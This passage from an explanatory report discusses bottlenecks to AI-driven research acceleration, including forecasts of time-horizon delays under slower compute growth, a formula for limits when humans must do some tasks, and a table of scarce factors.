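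Cunningham and colleagues also warn that a real acceleration could be temporary. Suppose training involves two processes that each take an hour, and AI helps with only one. Making that process ten times faster cuts the total from 120 minutes to 66, and making it infinitely fast saves only another six. Progress would surge and then slow until AI could improve the other process.

### What slower compute growth would do

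In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) asked how much progress would slow if compute grew less quickly. They measured progress by METR's time horizon. Both this horizon and OpenAI's total research and training compute had grown roughly exponentially up to 2025.

In one model, effective compute determines the time horizon, and algorithms improve only as fast as compute for experiments allows. If compute grows more slowly, developers therefore train smaller models than they otherwise would and also take longer to find better methods. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Going from a time horizon of 16 hours to a working month of about 170 hours would take two years at the 2019–2025 rate of one doubling every 7 months, and four years at half that rate.

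They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, which imply slower growth in compute after about 2028.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because models are further from them when compute growth slows. Including human researchers' contribution to algorithms in the calculation makes little difference. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, assuming the laboratory keeps hiring at the same rate.

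The evidence behind the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within only two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They found that time horizon rose fairly steadily with training compute, but the gains seemed to shrink slightly at the highest levels of compute. If that slowdown is real, one-week tasks would arrive 7 years late instead of 2.

Other evidence suggests the delays could be shorter. The benchmark study behind the ECI estimated that capabilities would keep improving at constant compute, though at a very uncertain pace, whereas in Whitfill and colleagues' model that improvement would slow towards zero. They also assume that labour can't replace compute for experiments, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. Their forecasts show how much a compute slowdown would delay progress if that assumption is right, but they aren't evidence that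 it is.

### Which factor is scarce under which assumptions

Human researchers could become the bottleneck if AI can do most research tasks but not all of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a formula for this case. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and has unlimited compute, the greatest possible increase in research capacity is:

1/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ, which must be below 1, describes how well progress on one task can make up for a lack of progress on another. If σ is 0.5, the limit is 4x when AI can do half the tasks, 100x when it can do 90%, and 10,000x when it can do 99%. The limit rises because people can concentrate on fewer tasks. Progress may therefore be able to speed up a lot even if a small share of the work can only be done by people.

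The assumptions in the table can hold together, and the main shortage can change as companies deal with each one.

| If this is true | The main shortage is | Adding this helps little |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas need tests close to the scale of the best models | Compute for experiments | More AI researchers |
| Small, well-chosen tests are enough | Research labour | More compute for experiments alone |
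| Most new methods pay off only in larger training runs | Compute for final runs | Better algorithms on the same chips |
| AI can't do some essential research tasks | Human researchers | More compute to run AI researchers |
| Experiments must follow one another | Time | More researchers working in parallel |
| Customers want much longer reasoning | Compute for serving models | A better model that few people can use |

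A company short of compute can eventually buy more if its models earn enough. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. But the company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so if its research ability suddenly jumped, it would at first be limited to the chips it had already ordered.
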